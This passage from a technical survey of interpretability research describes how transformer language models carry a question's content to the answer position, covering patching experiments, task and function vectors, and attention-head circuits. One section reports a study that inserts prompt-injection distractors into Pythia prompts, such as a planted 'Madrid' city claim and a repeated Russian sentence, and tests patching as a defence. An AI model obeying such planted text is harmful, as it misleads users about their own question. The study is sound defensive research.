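Some questions need an intermediate answer. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Pythia models, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts like this. The study filtered out prompts that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as naming Yoko Ono even when the prompt didn't mention "Imagine".

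To find out what a vector represented, they inserted it into another prompt that led the model to describe it. When the vector came from the last token of the first step, here "Imagine", the description named John Lennon, or the equivalent for other questions, in 41% to 78% of cases. This usually became possible in early layers, and the final answer appeared at the answer position in later ones.

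In these prompts, "Imagine" is a relay token whose representation can combine "performer" with the song's title. The answer position can then receive "John Lennon" from it without receiving the relation or the title separately. Biran and colleagues looked for this transfer with three methods, including knockouts over seven layers. At least one method detected it in 78% to 97% of correctly answered cases, mostly in the middle layers. These figures are generous because a case counted if any one method succeeded. The experiments didn't trace how the second relation, "spouse", reached the answer position.

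Timing may explain why models fail on questions even when they have learned both facts. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer, such as "John Lennon", first became readable at layer 8.9 on average in correct cases, and the first sign of transfer came at layer 10.2. In failed cases, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 11.9, but the transfer began at layer 7.5. The answer position may have read the relay token before the intermediate answer was there. But in Llama 2 13B, the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in failed cases than in correct ones.

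Biran and colleagues also took questions the model had failed, copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the computation continue. For 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and position, some pair of layers produced the right answer. This supports the idea that the late layers lacked knowledge or functions available in earlier ones. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a question counted as fixed if any one of many pairs worked, and some pairs may have worked by luck.

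### Questions with several correct answers

A model may also need to use the question repeatedly, as when it writes a list. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with requests such as "List three cities from China:". Each new city has its own answer position, so the model has to bring the subject, China, there again, along with information about which cities it has already named.

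Yan and Jia blocked the answer position from attending to the subject in all layers at once. This prevents a direct transfer through an unblocked layer, but it doesn't show at which layers the transfer normally happens. To find those layers, they compared each feed-forward layer's output with and without the block, measuring how much that output raised or lowered the scores of particular words. They also examined what attention brought from the subject in each layer.

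Attention brought in the subject in the middle layers, and feed-forward steps then raised the scores of all three cities, including any already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered their scores, and feed-forward steps lowered them further. The model therefore retrieved all the cities first and excluded the repeats only near the end.

The earlier answers also helped the model find new ones. When Yan and Jia stopped the answer position from attending to "Beijing", for example, feed-forward steps would tend to give less support to the remaining cities. So blocking only the subject would understate how much the model relies on knowing that the question is about China. Yan and Jia also found that when they stopped the answer position from attending to itself, late feed-forward steps compensated by raising the answers' scores more than usual.

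### Arithmetic with two layers of transfer

The narrowest transfer comes from arithmetic. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs to answer problems such as "42 + 20 − 15 =" correctly in one token, without writing out any steps. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

Their first technique, context-aware mean ablation, makes every token wait before it receives information about the others. For the token "20" in the example, the investigator runs the model on many prompts of the same form with "20" in the same place and random numbers elsewhere. After a chosen number of layers, the average vector from these runs replaces the original. In symbols, the replacement for token x_t after L layers is

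x̃_t = E[ m(x′, t, L) | x′_t = x_t ],

where m(x′, t, L) is the vector at position t after L layers of prompt x′. The average still reflects the number 20 and the type of problem, but not the values 42 and 15. At the equals sign, which is the answer position, it reflects none of the three numbers.

The second technique, attention-based peeking, is a knockout in which the investigator lists the positions that each token may read in each layer and sets all other attention scores to minus infinity. Mamidanna and colleagues always left the special start-of-text token readable, because removing it severely reduced performance.

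They combined the techniques in three stages:

1. All tokens wait for the first 15 layers, 0 to 14.
2. In the next few layers, the answer position may read every token. The other tokens may read only themselves and the start token.
3. In the remaining layers, the answer position may also read only itself and the start token.

Mamidanna and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the intact model's correct answers that the restricted model also gets right. On A + B + C, faithfulness stayed high when the tokens waited for up to 15 layers and collapsed when they waited for 16. The answer position therefore had to read the numbers in layer 15. After a 15-layer wait, reading in only layers 15 and 16 was enough for a faithfulness of 0.995. The answer position then computed for the last 15 layers without access to the numbers' tokens.

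The table gives results for Llama-3-8B with the same three stages throughout.

| Prompt | Accuracy of the intact model | Faithfulness of the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:" | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition as a story about cookies | 0.998 | 0.005 |
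| Addition in a line of Python code | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Faithfulness on A − B + C is only 0.312. The intact model also does badly on these problems, but its low accuracy doesn't automatically lower faithfulness, which counts only the problems it gets right. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model has no consistent method for solving them. Results from Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation, since it solves 97.7% of these problems and keeps a faithfulness of 0.967 under the same restrictions.

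Blocking single layers in the otherwise intact model confirmed that these layers matter in normal operation. When the answer position couldn't attend to the other tokens in layer 15, accuracy fell sharply on every task. Blocking layer 16 lowered accuracy on all but two tasks. On A + B + C, Mamidanna and colleagues could remove 59 of the 64 heads in the two layers and keep 95.5% accuracy. Three of the important heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

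The experiment shows when the numbers reach the equals sign but not when the operation does, because Mamidanna and colleagues varied the numbers and kept the plus and minus signs fixed when they computed their averages. The averaged vector at the equals sign could therefore already reflect that the problem was A + B − C. If so, the operation would arrive before the numbers, much as the relation arrives before the subject in factual recall. Averaging over prompts with different operators as well could test this.

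The long wait also depends on the method used to impose it. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other methods, including copying each token's starting vector and letting each token read only itself and the start token, and all four gave a faithfulness of zero. The early layers evidently do general work that the later layers depend on, even if the numbers in the question don't have to interact in those early layers.

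The results show that the model doesn't have to compute A + B at a relay token, because the answer position can take in the three numbers separately and compute the answer from them. The intact model may still compute A + B at a relay token, since the results don't rule that out. In the two-step factual questions, by contrast, "Imagine" often holds the intermediate answer. A model may need the relay when it has to look up a fact about one token before it can use another.

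### Cutting off the earlier tokens in late layers

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) left the early layers unchanged and altered what later layers could get from the preceding tokens. They tested four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on naming capitals, doing small sums, answering questions about a passage, and summarizing news.

In the clearest experiment, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vector at "Italy" with the vector at "France" from another prompt. In early layers, this changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". In roughly the top third of the layers it had no effect, so by then the model had already copied the country information it used for the answer to later positions. Because the swap changes only the country, it doesn't show when the model copies information about the kind of fact requested,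 here "capital".

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also froze the preceding tokens, so that every layer after a chosen one read the vectors from that layer. On questions about capitals, the models did as well as normal with these tokens frozen in about the top half of the layers, which shows that the tokens need no more processing there. The answer position could still read the frozen vectors, so for a stronger test the researchers replaced the earlier tokens' vectors with random ones of the same length. The models tolerated this only in about the top 30% of layers.

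The results on small sums seem to contradict *All for One*. Llemma, a model trained for mathematics, tolerated freezing from layer 16 of 32, but it tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of layers. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped the attention step from a chosen layer onward, performance fell to chance whichever layer they chose. They suggest that arithmetic may need attention through the last layer because every token matters.

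The difference in method may explain much of this. Mamidanna and colleagues let the answer position keep attending to itself and the start token, and found the start token essential. Skipping attention removes both, and the random vectors replaced the start token along with the rest. The losses could therefore reflect damage to the late layers rather than a need for the numbers. The two experiments also used different models, so a direct comparison would require testing both kinds of block on the same model.

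Questions about a passage gave less consistent results. Llama 2 7B matched its normal score with the earlier tokens frozen from layer 20, and Yi-6B from layer 25. Mistral-7B needed normal processing until layer 30 of 32. With random vectors, only Llama 2 reached its normal score. To answer these questions, the model has to extract a phrase from the passage, often of several words, and it may need to return to the passage for each word.

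### Is a short transfer in the middle layers general?

Studies repeatedly find that the middle layers move information to the answer position. These layers move the subject when Llama and Mistral models make lists, the intermediate answer in two-step questions, and the question in LLaVA models. In Llama-3-8B, the two layers needed for arithmetic are exactly halfway through the model. Because these results come from different tasks and laboratories, the middle layers are a reasonable place to start searching for short questions in standard transformers.

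The evidence for a *short* transfer is much weaker. Most of the other experiments used windows of seven or nine layers, which are too wide to distinguish a two-layer transfer from a gradual one. The two-layer result comes from two closely related Llama models. When Mamidanna and colleagues looked for a similar arrangement in Pythia and GPT-J, they settled on nine waiting layers followed by seven or eight transfer layers. Even then, the restricted models kept only 44% to 79% of the intact models' correct answers on problems with two numbers.

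Templates make a short transfer easier to find. In A + B + C, each number always has the same role and occupies one token, so the answer position can read the three numbers from known positions. Mamidanna and colleagues excluded models such as Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into digits. A short transfer worked perfectly even when the problem was put into words, as in "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:", but it failed almost completely on a two-sentence story that asked for the same addition.

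The story's failure doesn't prove that it needs a long transfer, because Mamidanna and colleagues used the layers they had found for A + B + C and didn't report a new search for the story. The numbers might cross in two other layers, which a search over waiting and transfer lengths would test. Or the story's tokens might have to exchange information before the answer position reads them, and letting those tokens read one another would test this.

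## Testing whether the answer position holds a request that can be moved to another prompt

Variengien and Winsor used request patching at every layer of 18 open models to test whether the answer position has received a usable request from the question. Attention knockout can't show what the position has received.

### Three ranges of layers in Pythia-2.8b

Their main example is Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers. It answered the story questions in the version where every prompt ends with "The answer is". Suppose again that prompt 1 asks for the city in Alice's story, which is London, and prompt 2 asks for the main character in Bob's story, which is set in Paris. Copying the vector from prompt 1 to prompt 2 had a different effect in each range of layers:

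- Before layer 13, the patch changed nothing, and the model gave "Bob" its full normal probability.
- At layers 15 and 16, the model answered "Paris" as reliably as it normally answers such questions.
- After layer 27, the model answered "London", with more than 80% of the normal probability.

At layers 15 and 16, the vector evidently held the request from prompt 1 but not yet its answer. Between layers 16 and 27, "Paris" was past its peak and "London" had not yet reached 80%, which suggests that the answer position was gradually taking in the answer from the story.

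Variengien and Winsor describe these ranges with three boundary layers. L1 is the last layer at which the target prompt's own answer keeps more than 80% of its normal probability. L2 is the layer at which the transferred request works best, and L3 is the first at which the source prompt's finished answer exceeds 80%. (The paper's written definitions swap the answers for L1 and L3, but its graph shows the order given here.) In Pythia-2.8b, L1, L2 and L3 are layers 13, 16 and 27.

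### Why the change is so abrupt

The rescaled accuracy for "Paris" jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. This fits Variengien and Winsor's suspicion that the model assembles most of the request at the question's tokens and copies it to the answer position at about layer 15. In a post about the work, Variengien describes L2 as an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer.

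The method also makes the change look sudden. After a patch at layer 14, later layers can still attend to the question in prompt 2. If layer 15 normally brings a large part of the request to the answer position, it will bring in "main character" and override the patch. The patch can therefore succeed only after the model has collected most of the question, even if some of the content arrived much earlier. Measuring accuracy makes the change look even more sudden, because accuracy changes only when "Paris" becomes more likely than "Bob". Patching the last few tokens of the question in layers below 15 would test the relay explanation more directly.

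### How widely the result holds

Variengien and Winsor studied 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was accurate enough. In 98 of them, patching at the best layer gave the transferred answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives the right answer. Variengien reports in the post that the figure was above 90% in 56 of them. The models ranged from GPT-2 small, with 125 million parameters, to Llama 2 70B.

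On the story questions, the transfer worked well in every model over a span of layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. The span was about the same in Falcon models with and without instruction training. In Llama 2 70B, the best layer was between layers 39 and 43 of 80 for every task. In the other models, it came earlier for simple pattern matching than for the other tasks. Variengien and Winsor don't know whether Llama 2 70B differs because of its size or its design.

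They also combined the three ranges into one score, the average rate at which patching gives the expected answer at each boundary layer:

score = ⅓ × [rate of "Bob" at L1 + rate of "Paris" at L2 + rate of "London" at L3]

After rescaling, 91 of the 106 combinations scored above 85%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because L1 and L3 are defined as layers where the expected answer has more than 80% of its normal probability, so only the middle term really tests whether a request can move.

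In their knockout experiments, Geva and colleagues found that the relation reaches the answer position before the subject does, but not what the relation does there. In factual recall tasks with questions such as "On which continent did Muhammad Ali live?", a patch in the middle layers transferred the relation to another prompt and left that prompt's subject unchanged. The answer position therefore holds a usable relation before it has retrieved the matching fact from the subject.

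Variengien and Winsor conclude that the vector reflects the question's meaning rather than its surface form, because requests also transferred from question-first to question-last prompts. But their example prompts repeat the question word for word in each template, so the test changes where the question appears and how the reply starts, but not how the question is worded. They also drew prompts at random from three templates, so about a third of the pairs shared a template. Patching between "What is the city of the story?" and a paraphrase such as "Where do these events happen?" would be a better test of meaning.

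The comparison with a natural reference prompt is more convincing, since the later components behaved almost the same way on that prompt as they did after patching. The patched vectors came from prompts that asked for the main character's name and went into prompts that asked for the season. Pythia-2.8b then gave the character's name an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. The transplanted request therefore seems to trigger the model's ordinary search for the answer.

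Request patching failed on abstract induction in large models. In this task, the model is given a pattern such as "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:" and has to continue it with "K". The request is just the label to look up, here "B". Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models have enough heads for some to copy the label to the answer position while others, in the same layers, search for its earlier occurrence. If so, no layer would hold the complete request before the search began. They haven't tested this explanation, but the failure shows that a model can answer correctly without holding a movable request at any single layer.

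### Overwriting a distractor

Moving a request between prompts might help counter prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input to make it do something other than what the user asked. Variengien and Winsor placed such distractors between a story and a question about its city, then patched in the request from one trusted prompt they had checked by hand.

They wrote two harmful distractors. The first, which caused errors in Pythia-410m, said that the next story is located in a city named, for example, Madrid. The second, which caused errors in Pythia-12b, repeated the Russian sentence for "The story takes place in a city named Madrid" seven times. As a control, they used an explicit instruction to answer every question with "Madrid", which neither model followed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

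| Model | Patch | No distractor | "Next story" distractor | Russian distractor | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | None | 97 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Pythia-410m | Trusted request | 100 | 70.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-12b | None | 100 | 90.5 | 15.5 | 100 |
| Pythia-12b | Trusted request | 98 | 89.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

The patch restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the distractors had replaced the request but left the story's content usable. In reply to a reader of the post, Alexandre Variengien guessed that the distracted model compiles a request like "find the token that followed this phrase before" instead of "find the city". The vector at the answer position thus reflects the request that the model compiled from the prompt, which may differ from the user's question.

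This isn't yet a defence against real attacks. Variengien and Winsor tested the patch on one question, two models and a few distractors of their own, and didn't compare it with other methods. The trusted prompt also has to ask the same question as the user, because the patch would turn any other question into one about the city.

Patching was less successful at detecting distractors. If patching in the trusted request changes the model's answer, or if the suspect prompt's vector changes the answer to the trusted prompt, the model was probably following a different request. In Pythia-12b, this test flagged 94% of prompts with the Russian distractor and 6% of prompts with no distractor. When the distractor named the correct city, the test flagged only 36% of prompts, compared with 21% for the harmless control. The test was therefore unreliable for determining whether a correct answer came from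 the question or the distractor.

### What a successful transfer establishes

These experiments show that the vector at the answer position is enough to switch a model from one simple question to another, but not that it contains everything the question asked. Each request in ORION concerns a single attribute, a limitation that Variengien and Winsor acknowledge. The basic story task has only three questions, and telling them apart takes less than two bits of information.

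A question such as "Which city did Alice leave before she met Bob?" has several parts. The answer position could hold some of them while later heads collect the rest from the question's tokens. Asked about more complex questions, Alexandre Variengien expected the result to generalize, but thought that the model might build the request in steps, representing first the person and then the attribute. Patching between questions that differ in one part, such as the person's name, and then between questions that differ in two could test this. If patching at a single layer moves both parts, the patched vector holds more than the type of answer.

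### Tasks shown by examples

Other researchers found movable vectors in prompts that contain no question at all. A model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" will often continue with "Yellow", having inferred from the examples that it should name a colour. This ability to pick up a task from the prompt is called in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model compresses the examples into a single vector at the last arrow and then applies that vector to the new word. In symbols,

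T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)),

where T is the model, S the examples, x the new word, A(S) the task vector, and f the rest of the computation, which no longer needs the examples.

To test this, they had to keep the new word out of the task vector and the examples out of the rest of the computation. They ran the model on the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow in one layer. They then ran it on "Corn →" alone, replacing the arrow's vector at that layer with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the saved vector, the models kept only 10% to 20%. As with requests, an intermediate layer worked best.

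The target prompt in that experiment contained no competing task, so the test was easier than request patching. Hendel and colleagues therefore also patched a task vector into prompts whose examples showed a different task. When the examples showed the task of picking the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts for picking the first, the model output the first item in 78% of cases. When the examples put verbs in the past tense, a vector for the "-ing" form made the model output that form instead in 95% of cases. The tasks were simple, and every answer was a single token.

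### Function vectors and the heads that write them

A second team traced the task to particular attention heads. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used the following procedure:

1. For each head j and task t, average the head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. Call this average ā_j(t).
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the examples' outputs, so that "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "cold".
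3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with ā_j(t), and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages.
5. Add up these heads' average outputs for one task to get its function vector: v(t) = Σ_j ā_j(t).

In GPT-J, they kept ten of the model's 448 heads. Most of the ten were in the early-middle layers, and from the last token the heads attended mainly to the examples' outputs. In Llama 2 70B, which has over 5,000 heads, they kept 100.

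Todd and colleagues then added the function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%, so the selected heads' outputs conveyed the task much more effectively. These percentages cover only words the model handled correctly when given ten examples.

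Function vectors also worked outside the format they came from. In GPT-J, the antonym vector raised how often the model gave an antonym after the text 'The word "x", means' from 1.5% to 55.2%. Across 20 other example layouts, function vectors raised average accuracy on prompts with no examples from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied considerably.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether the vector might carry only the type of answer, a concern that applies to request patching too. When they converted the function vector for capitals into scores for words, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built a new vector that matched the original on the 100 highest-scoring words but was otherwise free to differ. With the new vector, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. Information about the likely answers therefore accounted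 for much of the capitals vector's effect but very little of the antonyms vector's.

Some function vectors can be combined, which matters for questions with more than one part. Todd and colleagues took the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. The resulting vector should make the model give the capital of the last country. The model did this with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when given ten examples. The same arithmetic for translating the last item into French reached only 6%, compared with 45% with examples. Selecting an item can therefore be separated from transforming it in some tasks but not all.

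### What these heads contribute

The usual explanation for learning from examples had been the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of each kind did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the others. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. Some function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

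Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation of why such vectors work. They studied tasks with a few fixed labels, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Some heads moved the final vector towards the label words as a group, and others turned it towards the correct label. Without examples, a model often fails because its final vector isn't close to any of the labels, so the first group's output helps even though it doesn't favour the correct one. In classification, then, a task vector may work largely by moving the final vector towards the possible answers. Todd and colleagues' antonym result suggests that this explanation won't cover tasks with open-ended answers.

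Heads that respond to the task can also push the model away from the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. For example, the label might be A whenever the two numbers add up to more than 7. Wang selected heads whose outputs depended on the examples' labels and tested how each one affected the model's answer. Wang calls heads that moved the model towards the correct label "writers" and heads that moved it away "cancellers".

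Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule. In one combination, removing the writers lowered the correct label's advantage by 0.25 (in natural-log units), and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both left it unchanged, so a test that only removed the whole set at once would have shown no effect.

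The practical importance of the cancellers is less certain. The models chose between two labels and were right only 55% to 61% of the time, so they could barely do the tasks Wang studied. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with averages instead of zeros, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. The roles also depended on the task. Removing one group of cancellers made correct antonyms less likely, so those heads were helping on that task.

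Wang also chose heads differently from Todd and colleagues, who kept those with the largest positive average effect. That method would tend to leave out consistent cancellers, but because it averaged over many tasks, it could include a head that helps with most tasks and hinders a few. Anyone using such heads to study a particular question should therefore measure how much each one helps or hinders with that question.

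### Is a task the same thing as a request?

Task vectors and requests both form in the middle layers at the last token, and both can override a competing instruction in the target prompt. An example from Alexandre Variengien's post shows a difference between them. When the vector at the final colon of "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:" is copied into "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:", the model answers "3", the value of "B" in the new prompt. If the vector encoded the general task of repeating the earlier pattern, the model would answer "E", the letter that followed "C". The vector therefore contained the specific label to look up, "B".

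The task-vector procedure leaves out such specifics by design, because the vector has to work for any new word. Requests and tasks may therefore differ in how much they specify. The task "give the capital of a country" applies to many inputs, while the request "give the value of B" picks out one item in the context. A question about a story can contain both kinds of information.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples before it. A question stated once in words gives the model no examples to combine, so the model would need another way to build the vector.

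Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* For about 50 tasks, they extracted function vectors both from examples and from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%. However, the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt had only seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random sets of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but greater than chance.

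The heads important for instructions also helped somewhat with examples, more than the heads important for examples helped with instructions. Individual instruction heads had smaller effects, which suggests that the model spreads an instruction over more heads. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, as expected if they carried different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well. Davidson and colleagues point out that their results can't rule out a common representation that function vectors don't capture.

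Such a representation may exist in other heads. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, using English prompts, prompts in another language, and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts of the same type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction), largely regardless of the relation.

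Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. These heads were almost entirely different from the function-vector heads, though they were in similar layers. The researchers summed their outputs to get what they call concept vectors. In one test, a prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty", which Llama 3.1 70B would normally have translated. The antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words instead, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly favoured an opening bracket. The concept vectors from English, French and multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively. Overall, though, concept vectors had weaker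 effects than function vectors, and patching between formats still showed that the function-vector heads influenced the answer most.

These results seem to conflict with the transfer of requests between ORION's templates, possibly because request patching moves the whole residual stream, which would include the outputs of both kinds of head up to that layer. The templates were also much more alike, since all called for one word in ordinary text. Patching from a multiple-choice version of a story question into an open-ended one would help settle this. If the model answered with an option letter or a bracket, the request would include the format of the answer.

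A classifier can also identify a task from a vector that doesn't transfer the task to another prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify the task from the vector at a single token in prompts for Gemma 3 models. The classifiers succeeded at tokens throughout the prompt, but when Li and colleagues patched the vectors into prompts without examples, only the vector from the colon just before the answer reliably made the model do the task. So finding the question's content at a token doesn't show that the token holds a request the model can use.

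Even at that colon, some tasks didn't fit well into one vector. Two of the 14 simple tasks involved counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. On these, vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the models' normal accuracy. The models improved with more examples, so they had learned something that the patch didn't transfer. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track a changing state. A question like "How many of the characters are doctors?" might be hard to move to another prompt for the same reason.

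No experiment described here has moved a vector between a prompt that asks a question about a story and a prompt that implies the same question through examples. Pythia-2.8b would be a suitable model, since both Hendel and colleagues and Variengien and Winsor tested it. The source prompt could contain several short stories, each followed by the name of its city, with no question. The target prompt would tell a new story and ask for the main character. If the model answered with the new story's city, that would mean the later layers can use vectors from examples and vectors from questions in the same way. Patching from a question into a prompt with examples would show whether the exchange also works in reverse.

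## Identifying the attention heads that gather and use the question

Request patching moves everything the answer position holds at one layer, so it can't show which attention heads delivered the request or which later heads used it. To find these heads, an investigator can test each head individually and rank the results, trace the paths between the important heads, search for a set that works together, and remove that set to check whether the model's performance depends on it.

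### Ranking heads one at a time

Investigators first apply activation patching to one head at a time. They then rank the heads by how far each patch raises the expected answer's score above the original answer's.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues did this for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They ranked the heads on 200 pairs of prompts. To decide how many to keep, they patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on 100 other pairs. They then reported results on 500 further pairs. Separate prompts are necessary because the highest-ranked of 1,152 heads will have scored well partly by luck.

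### Patching the path from one head to another

Patching a head's output affects everything that comes after it. To find out whether a head matters because it changes where a particular later head reads, researchers use path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced. To test the path from an earlier head into a later head's query, an investigator would:

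1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save every head's output.
2. Recompute the later head's query with the earlier head's output taken from the altered prompt. All other heads keep their original outputs, but feed-forward steps along the way may respond to the change.
3. Run the original prompt with this new query, let everything after the later head compute as usual, and measure the change in the answer.

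The same steps work for keys and values, so researchers can distinguish effects on where the later head attends from effects on what it copies.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, using the John-and-Mary sentences. These sentences mention both people, name John again as the giver, and should end with "Mary". To make the altered prompts, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They worked backwards from the output and first found the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the end.

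Wang and colleagues then patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four important heads in layers 7 and 8. At the last token, these heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". When all four paths were patched at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

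The four heads do this with two signals, one for the repeated name itself and a stronger one for the position where it first appeared. The position signal comes from still earlier heads at the second "John". Replacing those earlier heads' outputs with their outputs from sentences with a different position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the four heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

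This was an early demonstration, in a real language model, of one group of heads gathering information and another group using it in their queries. But the sentence contains no explicit question, so the result is only an analogy for how heads might gather and use one.

### How much the circuit leaves out

The full circuit, the set of components that together do the task, has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values, the model kept 87% of its normal preference for the right name.

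A circuit can pass this test and still omit important heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from the whole model, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit C and the model M to respond alike when both lose the same heads K:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

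where F is the average logit difference between the two names. The full model's F was 3.56. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads gave small values, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets with values up to 3.09. The circuit is therefore a good account of normal operation and a poor guide to what happens after damage.

Knowing that the circuit detects repeated names helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. The task is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which compares the prompts GPT-2 small gets right with those it gets wrong.

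### Query patching and the search for filter heads

Sen Sharma and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about heads that use a question. In a typical prompt, they listed a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, then told Llama 3.3 70B to find the fruit. At the end of the prompt, some heads in the middle layers attended mainly to "Peach".

Query patching tested whether these heads' queries held the condition "is a fruit". A head's query from this prompt replaced its query in a prompt with a different list and a request for a vehicle, while the keys and values stayed the same. The head then attended to the fruit in the new list instead of the vehicle.

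Changing one head's query was often too weak to change the model's answer, since the other heads still searched for a vehicle. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for a set of heads to patch together. They gave each head a mask value m and set its query at the last token to

q = m · q_source + (1 − m) · q_target.

A head with m = 1 receives the source prompt's query, and a head with m = 0 keeps its own. An optimizer adjusted all the masks together to minimize

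loss = −(score of the desired item) + (average score of the other items) + λ · (sum of the masks).

The last term penalizes large sets. The search kept irrelevant heads when λ was too low and dropped necessary ones when it was too high. A value of 0.02 worked best.

The search used 1,024 examples and selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. When patched alone, one head raised the desired item's score by 3.5 and another by 1.4, but the twentieth-strongest raised it by less than 0.1, and a few did not raise it. Ranking heads by their individual effects would have placed many of the selected heads far down the list. For sets of the same size, the learned mask did better than ranking heads by these effects or by their attention.

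Patching all 79 queries raised the desired item's score by 9.03 on average. In 86.3% of 512 test cases, that item became the most likely one in the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues report this proportion as a causality of 0.863. It compares only the items in the list, so the desired item need not be the model's most likely next word overall.

Two refinements contributed to this figure. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, because the model may begin the search before it reaches the colon. Patching the colon alone gave 0.819. They also averaged each source query over versions of the prompt with the correct item in different places. Without averaging, the patch sometimes made the model choose the item in the same place as the source answer. Averaging raised causality by 7 to 10 points.

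### Removing the chosen heads

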